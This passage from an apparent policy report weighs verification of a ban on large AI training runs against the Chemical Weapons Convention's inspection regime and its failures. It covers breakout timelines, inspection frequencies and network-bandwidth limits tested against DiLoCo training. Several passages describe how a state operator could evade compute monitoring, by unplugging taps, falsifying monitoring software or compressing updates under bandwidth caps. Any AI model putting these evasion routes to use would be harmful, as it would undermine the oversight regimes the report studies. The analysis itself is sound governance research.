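| First convincing alarm | Days left, low case | Days left, middle case | Days left, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion begins | 74 | 281 | 790 |
| Experiments begin | 60 | 221 | 610 |
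| Main training run begins | 45 | 124 | 277 |
| Main training run ends | 30 | 75 | 180 |
| Others discover the finished model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telemetry would not normally show training until the experiments begin. Suppose inspectors then spend a week collecting readings, five days waiting for an explanation and two weeks inspecting the site, and governments take another two weeks to decide. The 40-day total is an assumption, and the process could take longer if the suspect refused entry. In the low case, governments would have 20 days left to act, or five if the alarm came at the start of the main run. In the middle case, they would still have six months after an alarm during the experiments, or 12 weeks after one at the start of the main run.

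Faster sensors would help little. Baker and colleagues note that saving a few hours on detection matters little if the discussions that follow take days. Governments could save more time by agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger an inspection or a pause, and on how long a suspect could delay before the delay counted as a violation.

Responding also takes time. Inspectors with control of a site's power could stop the training within hours, but a government that had decided to break the agreement might lock them out. If the other side could respond only by restarting its own frontier program, it would need at least 81 days under the same low-case assumptions. Even if it noticed the conversion on the first day, it would end up almost seven weeks behind if it took 40 days to check the evidence and decide what to do.

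## How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats convertible chemical plants

The chemical industry posed a similar problem long before AI. Many ordinary chemical plants could make weapons, but countries need them for medicines, plastics and farming. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons completely but lets civilian plants keep operating. Governments declare the plants that fall under its rules, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them. The Convention doesn't limit how many civilian plants a country has, how large they are or how quickly they can switch products.

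Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In September 2025, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Members have destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

### A ban that depends on purpose

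The Convention's negotiators knew that chemists would keep discovering toxic compounds and that a fixed list of banned chemicals would soon be out of date, so they based the ban on a chemical's intended use. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. A water company can lawfully store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that fills a bomb with chlorine has made a chemical weapon. The arms control researcher Jonathan Tucker explains this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007).

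Article V of the Convention also forbids states to build new plants for making chemical weapons or to modify existing plants for that purpose. A government would therefore break the treaty as soon as it began refitting a pesticide plant to make chemical weapons, before it had produced any. Inspectors would still have to infer the purpose of the work from the equipment, chemicals and records they found.

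### The dedicated weapons plants

The Convention is much stricter with plants that states built or used to make weapons. Fourteen states declared 97 such plants. By August 2025 they had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use, the OPCW reports.

A state that chooses to destroy a chemical weapons plant must demolish the buildings and destroy all the equipment, including standard equipment that any chemical company might use. Under the conversion rules in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a state can keep the standard equipment if it destroys all specialized equipment and removes any special features of the buildings. It must also justify the request, explain how it will prevent a "standby" weapons capability, and get the approval of the Convention's members. A converted plant may not handle the chemicals on the Convention's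 two strictest lists, and inspectors can enter it at any time for ten years.

After those ten years, the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states decides how closely to keep monitoring converted plants. Inspectors made 30 visits to Britain's former weapons plants before these checks ended in 2014. They still visit some converted plants elsewhere, including one in Russia and one in Iraq last winter.

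One rule in the Convention sets a minimum rebuilding time. A state could temporarily convert a chemical weapons plant to destroy weapons, but only if restarting production there would take at least as long as restarting it at a plant that had been closed but maintained. The Convention has no such rule for ordinary chemical plants, however quickly they could be converted to make weapons.

### How quickly an ordinary plant could convert

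The best-known estimate of how quickly plants could be converted is in *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), by an agency that advised the US Congress until 1995. The agency judged that some commercial plants could switch to making chemical weapons agents within weeks, though "this would not be a simple process." It thought multipurpose plants would be easier to convert than single-product plants.

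The same chapter gives a longer estimate of weeks to months for commercial pesticide plants, because they generally lack the materials, equipment and safety procedures for making nerve agents. A government could save time by accepting a poorer product and more danger to its workers. These are expert judgments from before the Convention took effect, and plants have become more flexible since then. Tucker notes that companies increasingly use automated equipment that can switch quickly from one product to another as demand changes.

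Besides the poison, an army needs munitions, a way to fill and deliver them, and trained troops. A state that had prepared these in advance could be ready soon after its first production run, much sooner than a state starting from nothing.

Chemical weapons production leaves traces that can last for weeks and sometimes years, and sensitive instruments can detect them at a few parts per trillion. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore doubted that a state could easily hide production at a known plant. But inspectors need close access, and the tests can produce false alarms. The agency also warned against concentrating inspections on a single chokepoint, because a violator could then focus all its effort on defeating them there.

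### Four groups of civilian activity

No inspection agency could monitor every chemical that someone might misuse, so the Convention lists the best-known weapons chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules, according to their danger and commercial value. A fourth group covers plants that make other organic (carbon-based) chemicals.

| Group | Typical use | A site must be declared if it handles more than | Inspectors may visit if it handles more than |
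|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons, with almost no peaceful use | Any amount, except under 100 grams a year in a research or medical laboratory | Same as for declaration |
| Schedule 2 | Limited commercial use | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale commercial use | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
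| Other chemical production facilities | Ordinary organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year in either case |

The Chemical Weapons Convention caps quantity only for Schedule 1 chemicals. Under its *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may never hold more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total across the country, or acquire more than 1 tonne in any year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons.

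The rules also limit equipment. A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must generally do so at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500. These limits prevent a lawful laboratory from becoming a weapons factory. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that large-scale use in a major war would take hundreds of tons. One tonne would be far too little for that, though far more than an assassination requires.

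States can use any amount of the other chemicals for peaceful purposes. Inspectors check that a plant's work matches its declaration and that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 plants, they also check that nobody has diverted the declared chemicals to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires inspectors to consider a site's "capability and convertibility" when they decide how often to return. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours.

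Inspection rules are looser for the bigger commercial groups. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires 120 hours' notice before inspectors visit a site and limits each visit to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The Convention's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* sets the same notice period and time limit for the fourth group, which excludes sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

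The Convention covers the fourth group of plants because they could be converted to make chemical weapons. The UK government's *OPCW Inspection Guidance* (2016) says they matter because of their versatile production capabilities. Tucker cites an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of them have equipment flexible enough to make weapons agents or their ingredients, whereas most Schedule 2 plants couldn't make Schedule 1 chemicals. The Convention therefore scrutinizes many Schedule 2 plants more closely than these flexible plants, which would be easier to convert.

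### How often a plant can expect a visit

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at sites in the fourth group, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites.

In November 2006, 77 states had declared 5,225 sites in the fourth group, Tucker reports. If the number is still similar, each site can expect a visit about once every 40 years:

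5,225 sites ÷ 130 inspections a year = 40 years

The true interval could be shorter, because some declared sites are too small to inspect and the number of sites may have fallen. In Britain, the number of organizations declaring such production fell from 134 in 2006 to 66 in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). If the world total had also halved, the average interval would be about 20 years.

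Britain's figures are similar. Its plants in the fourth group received 40 inspections from 2016 to 2025, while an average of 77 organizations a year declared such production. That is one visit per organization every 19 years. The ten years include the pandemic, when inspections almost stopped, but even at the 2024 rate of six visits a year, each organization would be visited less than once every 11 years.

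Sites can't plan around these averages, because the OPCW uses software that selects sites partly at random. But with 5,225 sites and 130 inspections a year, each site has only about a 2.5 percent chance of a visit in any one year. A site that made weapons for three months would have about a 0.6 percent chance of a routine visit during that time, though a later visit might still find chemical traces.

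The Convention also limits yearly inspections of a country's Schedule 3 and fourth-group sites to a combined total of three plus 5 percent of the number of declared sites, up to 20. A country reaches the limit of 20 at 340 sites. If it had 1,000, inspectors would need at least 50 years to visit them all. Assuming one site per organization, the formula allowed Britain six inspections in 2024, and it appears to have received all six.

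Better targeting would help more than a modest increase in the number of inspections. If Tucker's 10 to 15 percent still applies, about 520 to 780 of the 5,225 sites are flexible enough to cause concern. Inspectors could visit each of these every four to six years if they used all 130 annual visits on them. The treaty makes this difficult because inspections must also be spread fairly among regions. Some developing countries have also resisted more inspections of the fourth group because they would bear more of the burden.

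The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Its director-general warned in March that the 2026 plan might not be achievable because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

### Tucker's criticism and the changes since

Tucker argued in 2007 that the ban was much broader than the system for checking it. Routine inspections focused on the chemicals listed in the schedules, which gave states a reason to develop unlisted poisons. The negotiators had tried to cover this gap in four ways: visits to the fourth group, chemical sampling, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and enforcement by national governments. Tucker thought members had failed to use any of them effectively.

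The most obvious omission was most of the Novichok family, nerve agents that Soviet military chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Russia refused to acknowledge this work, and several Western governments feared that listing the agents would help others make them. Members finally acted after an attacker used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The following year they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, including Novichok agents, in the first change to the lists since the Convention took effect, as the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records. Even so, any list will lag behind new discoveries.

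Inspectors also have more time for industry than they did. In 2005, they spent 15,519 inspector-days watching states destroy weapons and only 2,651 on civilian plants, of which 1,272 went to the fourth group. Tucker wanted to move inspectors from weapons destruction to civilian plants. Now that the declared stockpiles are gone, inspectors no longer have to watch their destruction, and nearly two-thirds of industry inspections go to the fourth group. Visits are still so far apart, however, that this is far from regular monitoring.

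Progress on sampling has been slower. Inspectors rarely took samples at commercial plants in the Convention's first decade, partly because companies feared losing trade secrets. The OPCW began a sampling trial at Schedule 2 plants in 2006. In Britain, inspectors have since taken samples at plants in the fourth group, during one visit in 2024 and one in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The treaty provides for sampling at these plants only to check for undeclared chemicals on the schedules, so a new poison that isn't listed could still escape detection.

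Routine inspections also depend on honest and timely declarations, because inspectors choose only from declared sites. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that declared relevant activities for 2024. Twenty-one of them missed the deadline, and Kuwait's declaration was almost a year late. Most of the delays are probably innocent, but inspectors can't plan properly with old information.

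National enforcement is also uneven. Britain's authority collects information from about 350 organizations each year and licenses anyone who holds Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2025, only 14 of the 24 states in a United Nations conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction had comprehensive laws to carry out the Convention. Five had partial laws and five had none, including two that had not joined the Convention.

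### The inspection that no one has requested

Under the Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, declared or not, anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote to stop it. This is a strong power on paper because a state can't block an inspection with the votes of just a few allies.

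As of October 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW. By 2007, the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations, but had not requested an inspection of any of them.

Tucker gives several reasons for this reluctance. The accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence. Inspectors might find nothing, especially if the accuser didn't know the exact location. The accused could retaliate by demanding to inspect a sensitive site in the accuser's country. A request would also look hostile, so governments often prefer to raise their concerns privately. Each year without an inspection makes the first request a bigger political step.

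Tucker suggested using challenge inspections first for less dramatic questions, such as whether a particular plant should have been declared. Members haven't taken up the idea, though the OPCW holds practice inspections. A government thinking of converting a plant would have good reason to doubt that other members would request a challenge inspection against it.

The OPCW's director-general said in March 2026 that the organisation had no authority to act on its own initiative over allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, and that no state had made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action. Sudan's declaration for 2024 listed no relevant activities.

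### How states have broken the ban

The worst known violations took place in Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified in January 2016 that these had been destroyed. But Bashar al-Assad's government had kept part of its program secret and went on using chemical weapons.

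Since Assad's fall in December 2024, inspectors have been trying to find out what Syria had hidden. The OPCW reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved and that inspectors had visited 20 of them by March 2026. Nineteen of 26 questions about Syria's declarations were still open. Inspectors had expected to find 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, but officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard.

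The Syrian government and its armed forces ran this weapons program. Civilian industry still mattered because OPCW investigators have attributed several of the attacks to chlorine, an industrial chemical that isn't on any of the convention's schedules and that the air force could use without converting a chemical plant. In January 2026, investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurized cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

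The accusations against Russia mostly involve much smaller amounts of poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack. In 2020, OPCW laboratories confirmed that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a nerve agent similar to the newly listed Novichoks but not on the schedules. He survived, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that he had been poisoned again, with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Russia denies responsibility for these poisonings.

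Epibatidine isn't on the schedules either. In his reply to the five governments, the director-general said that the ban covers using any toxic chemical to kill, whatever the chemical's source. The purpose rule therefore covered epibatidine, but it couldn't prevent the killing.

Public evidence doesn't establish where the poisons used in Salisbury and against Navalny were made. A small laboratory could make enough for an assassination, so these cases are weak evidence about large civilian plants. The Novichok agents originated in a Soviet military program, which makes a state source more likely than a converted commercial factory.

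OPCW tests have found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. The Convention allows police to use CS to control riots but bans it as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons, and the tests did not identify who used the gas. As with chlorine, a violator could divert a lawful product to a banned use without converting a plant.

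None of these cases is a proven example of a government converting a commercial plant to make chemical weapons. Inspections may have deterred some governments from trying, but the lack of proven cases is weak evidence of deterrence because plants go so long between inspections. The known violators also had little need to convert a plant. Syria had built its weapons program before it joined the Convention, and the poisonings blamed on Russia did not require a factory.

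## Where the comparison between chemical plants and data centers holds

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force for almost 30 years, and thousands of chemical plants that could be converted to make weapons have kept running throughout. This suggests that a ban can last without removing the ability to break it, which is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to limit AI training and keep commercial data centers open. *The Future of Chemical Weapons* (Tucker, 2010) put the number of countries with chemical weapons at about half a dozen, down from nearly twenty in the 1980s.

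Governments discussed each other's latent capability in public. In 2005, the US State Department reported that China could quickly mobilize its chemical industry to make many kinds of chemical agents. In 2008, the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran kept dual-use plants intended to make such agents in times of need. All three countries stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

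Writers on AI already use the Convention as a model for inspections and institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names it as a possible model for an AI treaty with its own inspectors, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses the OPCW as a case study. They have few precedents to choose from. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War that required verification, the Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Members of the European treaty have abandoned it. The comparison of conversion times sets expert judgments about chemical plants beside separate estimates for data centers, and does not come from these works.

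*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) overstates how hard the OPCW's checks make it for states to keep a secret weapons program, which is its reason for proposing similar checks for AI. Syria hid part of its program for more than a decade after joining, and inspectors are likely to visit most declared civilian sites only once in several decades. The record supports only the weaker claim that the chemical weapons ban has survived alongside latent capability, and it is unclear how much the inspections contributed.

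| Point of comparison | Flexible chemical plants | Data centers | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to convert | Weeks to months | Days to months | Roughly equal |
| Time from conversion to a usable product | Short, once production starts | About 2 to 20 months | Data centers |
| Still missing after that | Munitions, delivery systems, trained troops | Often very little | Chemical plants |
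| Amount that matters | Hundreds of tons for a major war | One finished model | Chemical plants |
| Evidence left behind | Chemical traces | Records that the operator may control | Chemical plants |
| Suppliers | Many, in many countries | A few advanced chip makers | Data centers |
| Growth | Slow | Doubles every seven to eight months | Chemical plants |

### From conversion to a usable weapon

Tucker describes a breakout scenario from the defense analyst Michael Moodie. A state does its research and small-scale tests in secret, spreads the capability through its civilian industry, and converts one or more flexible plants in a crisis. Its rivals then have little time to improve their defenses. A training limit has to withstand a similar breakout, with data centers in place of the plants. The main difference is how much of the industry could take part. Perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the plants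 in the Convention's fourth group are flexible enough, while most recent AI chips can both train and run models.

States agreed to the chemical weapons treaty even though civilian chemical plants can be converted quickly to weapons production. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assessed how easily outsiders could tell military from civilian uses of 24 weapons technologies. Conversion speed was one of their four tests, and chemicals did badly on all four.

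Inspectors have more time to act after a data center is converted than after a chemical plant is. A chemical plant can produce a usable batch soon after it starts, and every further tonne adds to the stockpile. A data center still has to complete experiments, the main training run and post-training. For regaining the old frontier, these steps take 60 days in the low case and 610 days in the high case. If inspectors stop the main run halfway, the violator is left with a weaker model.

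The advantage reverses after production, because a government that has made nerve agent still has more to do. The Convention also bans these later steps. According to the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), it covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, the equipment for using them, and any military preparations for chemical warfare. Vaynman and Volpe mention special units and distinctive delivery systems as signs that can reveal a program. Tucker adds that a new agent must store well, disperse well and be cheap to make, and that the attacker needs antidotes for its own troops.

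Attackers can skip most of this, with poorer results. In 1990, Tamil Tiger rebels in Sri Lanka took chlorine cylinders from a paper mill and released the gas upwind of an army fort. They injured more than 60 soldiers and overran the fort, but some of the gas drifted back over Tamil territory, which angered their supporters. Insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2007 but stopped within months because the explosions burned much of the gas.

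A trained model needs far less preparation. An operator could copy even a large one to another site in about a minute over a fast link. It could then run on commercial chips previously used to serve customers, so a country with a large AI industry already has the equivalent of a delivery system. An army would still need time to connect the model to its weapons and train its officers, but a government could use it for cyberattacks or AI research almost at once. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a system that detects a banned run only after someone has copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that nuclear weapons have no direct equivalent to the release of a model's weights. Chemical weapons have none either, since a government has to make every tonne of sarin.

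The extra steps also make a chemical program more likely to be detected. Suppose other countries have a 30 percent chance of noticing each step of a violation, independently of the other steps. A chemical program with ten steps, such as converting plants, filling shells and training troops, would escape notice about 3 percent of the time. An AI program with three steps would escape notice about 34 percent of the time.

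### Did the ban work because the weapons were not worth much?

Thränert and Tucker (2007), in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, give some support to this explanation. They write that by the early 1990s the United States and Russia had lost interest in large stockpiles of chemical weapons, which lacked the strategic and political importance of nuclear arms and could spread widely in the developing world. Even in the First World War, gas caused less than 3 percent of the dead and wounded.

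Chemical weapons also provide the main evidence that states can agree to ban a weapon that works. The war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s showed that gas could be useful in static trench warfare against poorly protected troops. According to the National Defense University, the extensive use of gas in that war spurred efforts to strengthen the ban on chemical weapons.

But several of the countries that seemed to value chemical weapons most stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tucker counted only eight non-members in 2010, and public sources named four of them (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and Syria) as likely possessors. Some analysts called Syria's arsenal a "poor man's atom bomb" that partly offset Israel's nuclear weapons. If governments expect much more from frontier AI than they did from nerve gas, the leading countries may be the hardest to bring into an agreement. Daley similarly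 argues that a leader expecting a lasting, decisive advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring.

Governments' beliefs about the danger could change this. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better. A government that thought superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens would have little reason to build it, however powerful it was. The military value of nerve gas was much easier to judge because armies had used it.

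### Letting inspectors in

Vaynman and Volpe explain the treaty more by what inspectors would learn than by the weapons' value. Inspectors need close access when military and civilian uses look alike, but that access exposes other secrets when armed forces and industry use the technology widely. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in a "dead zone". Of the five such cases they found, only modern biotechnology had produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

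Chemical weapons avoided the dead zone because only specialized units used them, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of an army. Chemical companies worried about trade secrets, but their technology was mature, they were used to inspections at home, and the treaty let them cover sensitive equipment. Biotechnology companies had more secrets to protect and strongly opposed inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, but their forecast is about controls on military uses. Inspectors enforcing a training limit would only have to distinguish large training runs from other work, not military AI from civilian AI. Inspections could still expose secrets, and here AI is closer to biotechnology than to chemicals, because AI developers guard their methods much as biotechnology companies do. Daley notes that a single cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies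 and military programs, and that inspectors could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power.

Inspectors would also find less evidence after a training run than after chemical production. Sarin and the industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, odorless liquids, but a laboratory can tell them apart by testing a sample. A training run leaves logs and a finished model, which its operator can delete or hide. An inspector who arrives a month after the run may find the same chips doing their usual lawful work. Harack and colleagues would therefore build verification around the chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms.

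*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) overstates the difference between chemicals and AI when it says that states can observe chemical facilities but not AI software. Large data centers are also visible and need a lot of power and cooling, and chemical production is becoming easier to hide. Tucker describes reactors the size of credit cards. Hundreds or thousands of these can work in parallel, which could in effect shrink a plant to the size of a bedroom. A former Soviet military chemist also said that ordinary pesticide plants could make some Novichok ingredients, which lacked the usual chemical signatures of nerve agents.

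### Few chip makers and fast growth

AI's clearest advantage over chemical weapons is that its hardware supply is easier to control. In 2023, three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) made the world's most advanced processors, and TSMC dominated. Chemical weapons ingredients are harder to control because companies in countries outside the main group of cooperating exporters have sold restricted items to Iran, and some states make restricted ingredients from simpler, uncontrolled chemicals.

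*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. The concentration also does little to prevent conversion, since control over new chips can slow the growth of the civilian base but doesn't affect chips already installed. Most of those are in the United States, one of the countries the limit would have to bind.

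As computing power grew, inspectors would cover a smaller share of it each year. The OPCW visits about 2.5 percent of the plants in the fourth group each year. If AI inspectors started with the same share of the world's computing power, and that power tripled each year while their capacity stayed fixed, their share would fall to 0.3 percent after two years. Larger sites would help, because each visit would cover more chips.

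### Which treaty devices transfer

| Device in the Convention | Does it transfer? | What a training limit would need |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yes | Lists of chips, clusters and large jobs, with updates much more often than once a year |
| Thresholds by capability | Yes | Levels that fall as training methods improve |
| Random inspections | Partly | Protected records of what chips did between visits |
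| Challenge inspections | Partly | Access within hours, and regular use |
| Ban by purpose | As a legal rule | A measurable limit beside it |
| Protection of trade secrets | Partly | Tools that reveal compliance and little else |
| Sampling for traces | No | Evidence collected while the chips are working |

Compute thresholds would need updating more often than those in the Convention, because a given amount of computation produces a better model each year, while a tonne of sarin is no deadlier than it was in 1997. Members of the Convention took 22 years to change its lists of chemicals for the first time. The thresholds would also have to cover models that developers never release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, keeps it private, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold.

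The Convention's notice periods would be far too long for data centers. Inspectors give most civilian plants 120 hours' notice. In that time, 100,000 H100-equivalents (by 8-bit speed) running at half their top speed could perform 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 43 times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and Scher and colleagues' plan for finding chips both include challenge inspections. Baker and colleagues note that the Convention's challenge inspections have gone unused. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring each major party to request a few inspections every year, so that a request would no longer amount to an accusation.

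A ban by purpose would cover new training methods automatically, just as the Convention covers new poisons. But it would not be enough alone, and Harack and colleagues leave out agreements that depend only on intent because inspectors can't observe it. The Convention also has a test of type and quantity, and total computation could serve as the quantity test for AI.

The Convention's enforcement system is a poor model. The Heritage Foundation's critique, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that the treaty would probably be unenforceable, partly because enforcement falls to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end the international investigation that had blamed Syria's government for chemical attacks. The United States and China, the two countries most able to break a training limit, also have vetoes.

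## Letting data centers serve users while blocking training

A government that decides to break a training limit can expel the inspectors. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, after seals and cameras had shown for eight years that its reactor at Yongbyon was shut down. The seals and cameras could not prevent it from restarting, and the reactor was running again about two months later.

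Measures for data centers differ in the same way. Some only reveal conversion to training, while others would also delay it after inspectors left, because the operator would first have to buy parts, break a lock or replace chips. Network taps, which copy traffic for inspectors to check, only reveal conversion. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they can be installed in any existing AI data center, but an operator could unplug them in moments.

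A delay matters only if it holds up the whole program. If an operator needs two months to link its servers anyway, a lock that takes two months to break costs it nothing. The table gives rough estimates of the delay each measure could cause after inspectors leave:

| Measure | How an operator could undo it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitors and taps | Unplug them | None |
| Bandwidth limits in software | Change the settings | Hours |
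| Slow network parts, with the fast ones stored nearby | Refit the fast parts | Weeks |
| Slow network parts, with the fast ones sent abroad | Buy or make new parts, then fit them | Two to three months |
| Gathering chips in monitored sites | Lock out the inspectors | None |
| Chips that need a license | Break the lock or forge the license | Days to years |
| Fixed sets and inference-only chips | Alter the chips or use older ones | Possibly years, but little while older chips remain |

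Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Five include bandwidth limits, four include switches that shut chips down, three include licenses, and only MIRI's would gather chips in monitored sites.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

Interconnect limits allow fast links within a group of chips, called a pod, but only very slow links between pods. Each pod can hold a whole model, so it can serve users on its own. Training across many pods stalls because the copies of the model can't combine their updates quickly enough.

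Scher and Thiergart calculated a possible limit on the data leaving each pod of 128 H100s, using Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Ordinary training would send out 131 gigabytes per second, while answering users would take about 85 kilobytes per second. They assumed that low-communication training could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second, so they set the limit at 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second to make even that kind of training about 100 times slower.

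At that speed, loading the model onto its chips would take 75 days. Operators would therefore need a switch that opens a fast channel, perhaps once every 48 hours, with cameras watching it. Inspectors might also enclose each pod in a metal cage to block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart think all this would take less than two years to introduce, mostly with existing technology.

The four-chip test that Sarbakysh and Moskvin published in July 2026 was also a prototype of such a limit. MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised the work. Software on each of the two nodes measured the traffic between them and raised an alert if it was too high. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), eight times Scher and Thiergart's.

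| Job | Traffic between nodes | Within 1 MB/s? |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | About 0.01 MB/s on average | Yes |
| Images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s | Yes |
| Five-second videos | Less than images, in widely spaced bursts | Yes |
| Ordinary training | 2,000–3,000 MB/s | No |
| DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between | No |

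DiLoCo, in which nodes train separately and rarely exchange updates, cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alert. If the network had enforced the limit instead of just reporting breaches, sending that data would have taken 28 hours.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype unrealistic in several ways. Commercial services use far more chips, larger models and more complicated ways of dividing the work. The operator also controls the monitoring software and could easily falsify its reports. The software took readings only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, although a second alert counted total traffic over an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic version of DiLoCo.

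The proposed limit would also need to change for larger nodes. At the speeds Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite for DeepSeek-R1, a rack of 72 chips would need 1.4 MB/s for text alone. If image traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, the rack would send 25 MB/s. Average use may be much lower. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that Google's text services need only about 0.02 MB/s per 100 H100-equivalents, but that estimate averages over all of Google's chips, including many that do other work. Inspectors would probably have to set separate limits for text and images, or require operators to compress images heavily.

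A higher limit would leave more room for training, particularly if the operator also compressed its updates, which the prototype did not test. With Covenant-72B's compression, each update for a 671-billion-weight model would take up about 18 gigabytes. The table shows how much longer training would take if each step lasted 10 seconds, each pod could hold a whole copy of the model, and the chips waited during exchanges:

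| Steps between exchanges | Limit of 1 MB/s | Limit of 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as for Covenant-72B | 62 times as long | About 490 times as long |
| 500, as in the DiLoCo test | 4.7 times as long | 30 times as long |

A determined government might accept training that took five times as long, which would extend the 15-day main run in the low estimate to 75 days. No one has shown that compression this strong works with exchanges this rare on a model this large, and the resulting model would probably be worse. Even so, the figures support the stricter limit, with exceptions for services that need more.

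Interconnect limits have two other gaps. A pod can still train a model by itself, and 128 H100s at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's proposed ban, in about seven and a half months. The limits are also weaker against reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, and according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, they probably would not slow it much on their own. The paper estimates that stricter checks, such as rerunning a sample of a data center's answers, could delay training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Those checks depend on inspectors, however, and would end when the inspectors left.

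The *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* review from April 2026 rates external networking limits as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no basic research. The cheapest version, software like the prototype's, takes a few person-weeks to install, but an operator could switch it off almost at once. Replacing the fast cables and switches with slow ones costs more but is harder to reverse. Scher and Thiergart concede that a state leaving the treaty could still undo the replacement easily.

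How easily an operator could restore a data center's ability to train depends on where the fast network parts are. If they were stored on site, technicians might refit them in a few weeks. If inspectors had sent them abroad, the operator might need three months to replace them, which would raise the low estimate for regaining the old frontier from 81 days to 157. China could probably recover faster than most countries because Huawei makes network equipment. Inspectors would therefore have to look for hidden stocks of network parts as well as chips, and the network parts are easier to hide.

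### Gathering chips in monitored sites

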